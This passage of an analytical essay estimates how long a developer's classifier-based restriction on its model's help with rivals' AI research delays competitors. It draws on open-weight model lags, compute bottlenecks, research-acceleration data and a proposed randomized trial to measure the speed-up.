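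On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by Moonshot in China, with a score of 337. Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Kimi's weights had been public for 29 days by then, so a rival denied access to Fable 5.1 had to wait only 64 days for a model with an equal score. With a 64-day lag, the delay in the first example falls from four days to three. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, matched Fable 5 after 175 days.

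Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months on its index, though another Epoch page gives three months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete to estimate a lag of 4.4 months.

Estimates of how far open models lag depend heavily on the test used. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions or similar ones, which raises scores more than it improves a model's ability to solve new problems. Frontier research consists largely of new problems, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide to how long a rival has to wait for equally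 good help.

Many rivals won't have to wait for an open-weight model. OpenAI describes no classifier for AI research on GPT-6 Astra, so an American start-up that Fable refuses can ask Astra instead, although OpenAI's contract also forbids developing competing models. If Astra is as good at the task, *s* is close to zero. Chinese companies have to find a reseller first, because OpenAI doesn't serve them.

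A developer can make a restriction's effect last longer by releasing a better model and restricting that one too. If Anthropic did this often enough to stay ahead throughout the project in the first example, the rival would lose the full 0.6 months, or 18 days. The rival would always be working with slightly older tools, but by the argument above, it still couldn't fall behind its original schedule by more than the age of those tools.

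### When chips are the bottleneck

The formula treats a project as a series of tasks that people and models could finish sooner with better help, but much of the time in AI research goes into waiting for chips. Suppose a team's experiments each take ten days to run, and its engineers prepare the next one in the meantime. Preparation takes four days with the best model and six with the next-best. The restriction wouldn't delay the team, because the chips are busy for ten days either way.

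Time spent waiting for chips can't count as restricted work, so it limits *f*. Suppose that in the second example, restricted tasks take up 60% of the staff's working time, but half the project is spent waiting for experiments and training runs. Then *f* is 0.3, *F* falls from 2.08 to 1.54, and the delay falls from 6.2 months to 4.2.

Kernels are an exception, because a better kernel gets more work out of the same chips. Suppose attention operations take 40% of the time in a training run, and the best model writes attention kernels that run 1.5 times as fast as the next-best model's. A run that takes 104 days with the slower kernels would take 90 with the faster ones. A rival that is short of chips can't easily make up those 14 days by hiring more engineers. Anthropic's restriction on kernels for unusual chips may therefore delay a Chinese developer longer than the formula's estimate, provided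 its engineers can't write equally good kernels.

Which of these effects is larger depends on how much progress comes from chips rather than ideas. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. He reported that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that outsiders had typically overestimated the amount. Even so, he called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

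Developers find better algorithms by running experiments. A company may try hundreds of ideas before it uses a few of them in a training run of moderate size. A rival with few chips might have enough computing power for the final run but not for all the experiments that led to it. Claude can write the code for a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but the rival still has to choose which ten to run. Choosing well takes research judgement, where Anthropic and METR both found Claude weaker.

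The strongest evidence against a tight compute bottleneck is Anthropic's own acceleration. Davidson notes that its pace of progress roughly doubled while growth in its training compute did not speed up. That shouldn't have happened if extra research labour were nearly useless without faster growth in compute. Davidson still thinks compute could plausibly cap progress at several times today's pace, because a doubling is too small to test that view. Some new methods may also work only at scales a developer hasn't yet reached, in which case researchers working faster would run out of things to find until they got more chips.

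Anthropic also has far more chips than most of the companies it restricts. A rival with a tenth as many could reach the bottleneck much sooner, so help with writing code may be worth less to it than to Anthropic.

### Could a small delay grow?

If better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models, a delay today could affect all later progress. Davidson divides this loop into three stages. A more capable model does more research work, that work increases total research effort, and the increased effort produces a more capable model. Each stage can be strong or weak. If chips limit the second, for example, even a large gain in the first adds little to total effort.

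Suppose a rival's next model takes 12 months to develop, and each new model lets it work 1.2 times as fast on the one after. The following generations take 10 months, 8.3 months and 6.9 months. If a restriction delays the first model by one month, every later model also arrives one month late. That month is 8% of the first generation's development time and 14% of the fourth's, so the same delay adds more and more to a competing developer's lead in capability. The developer still gains only one month for safety research, and has to do that research while models are changing faster.

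The delay can grow if the substitute is also delayed. Moonshot is one of the companies Anthropic is trying to restrict, and it makes Kimi, the open-weight model that other restricted companies would turn to. If losing Fable's help made the next Kimi three weeks late, those companies would wait three weeks longer too. A company that releases a model late can also lose customers and investors, which leaves it less money for chips.

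So far there is little sign of this. By Raschka's count, the lag for major open-weight models was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Those lags show no clear trend, although Anthropic's progress sped up over the same period. Mozilla found that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed ones. Distillation may be part of the reason, because a leader that advances faster also gives its followers better models to distill from.

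The evidence on whether the loop is speeding up the leader is mixed. After METR's November assessment, Davidson thought a self-sustaining acceleration was moderately more likely. Anthropic's capability score had risen by about two years' worth of earlier progress, and METR found much more additional research labour than he would have expected from that rise. But he wrote that the evidence "could still go either way".

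nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running LessWrong thread, made a good argument against compounding. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's progress became about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's became about twice as fast in late 2025. Each company sped up once and then progressed at a roughly steady rate. Coding agents were too weak to explain OpenAI's change in 2024, so Anthropic's may also have come from reasoning training, which it adopted on a large scale later. Epoch AI likewise found that the earlier acceleration coincided with reasoning models. It appeared on three of the four measures Epoch tried, and was missing from one based on programming tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools.

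Anthropic interpreted its own data similarly in September, describing Mythos Preview as a single jump that had raised the whole trend. METR's November data, which included unreleased models, made a jump alone look unlikely. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replotted the data and found that they fit a jump followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. That would still be a large acceleration. But if progress were compounding, the line would keep getting steeper, and there are too few models since the jump to tell whether it does.

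### The most useful measurement

A trial that timed restricted tasks with and without the best model would narrow the estimate most. In the table of single changes, *s* made slightly more difference than *r*, but there are already several estimates of *s*, ranging from about two to ten months. No published test measures *r* for most of the tasks that Anthropic restricts. *f* would be hard to measure without a rival's records, and *q* would be hard to measure because people who get past a classifier try not to be noticed.

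Anthropic could measure *r* with its own staff. It would collect a few hundred real tasks in distributed training, chip design and kernel writing, and randomly choose whether an engineer does each one with the newest Fable model or with the Opus model that answers flagged requests. It would then compare how long the engineers took to get a working result. Speed alone can mislead, so other engineers would check the results without knowing which model was used. This trial would avoid the main weakness of the staff survey, because nobody would have to guess how long a task would have taken otherwise. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes how these capabilities are getting harder to measure with standard tests, and the trial would help with that problem too.

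Publishing the result would show rivals how much they could gain by getting around the classifier. OpenAI accepted a similar drawback when it released its loss data. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but that shared safety measures were more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic could instead give the result only to METR.

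The existing evidence suggests that a restriction like the one on Fable 5.1 causes very little delay. If *f* is between 0.1 and 0.3, *r* is between 1.1 and 1.5, *s* is between two and eight months, and *q* is 0.3, a year-long project is delayed by anywhere from less than a day to about three weeks. These values are guesses, but they fit the evidence reasonably well. If the trial showed that *r* was 3 for distributed training and chip design, the upper figure would rise to more than two months.
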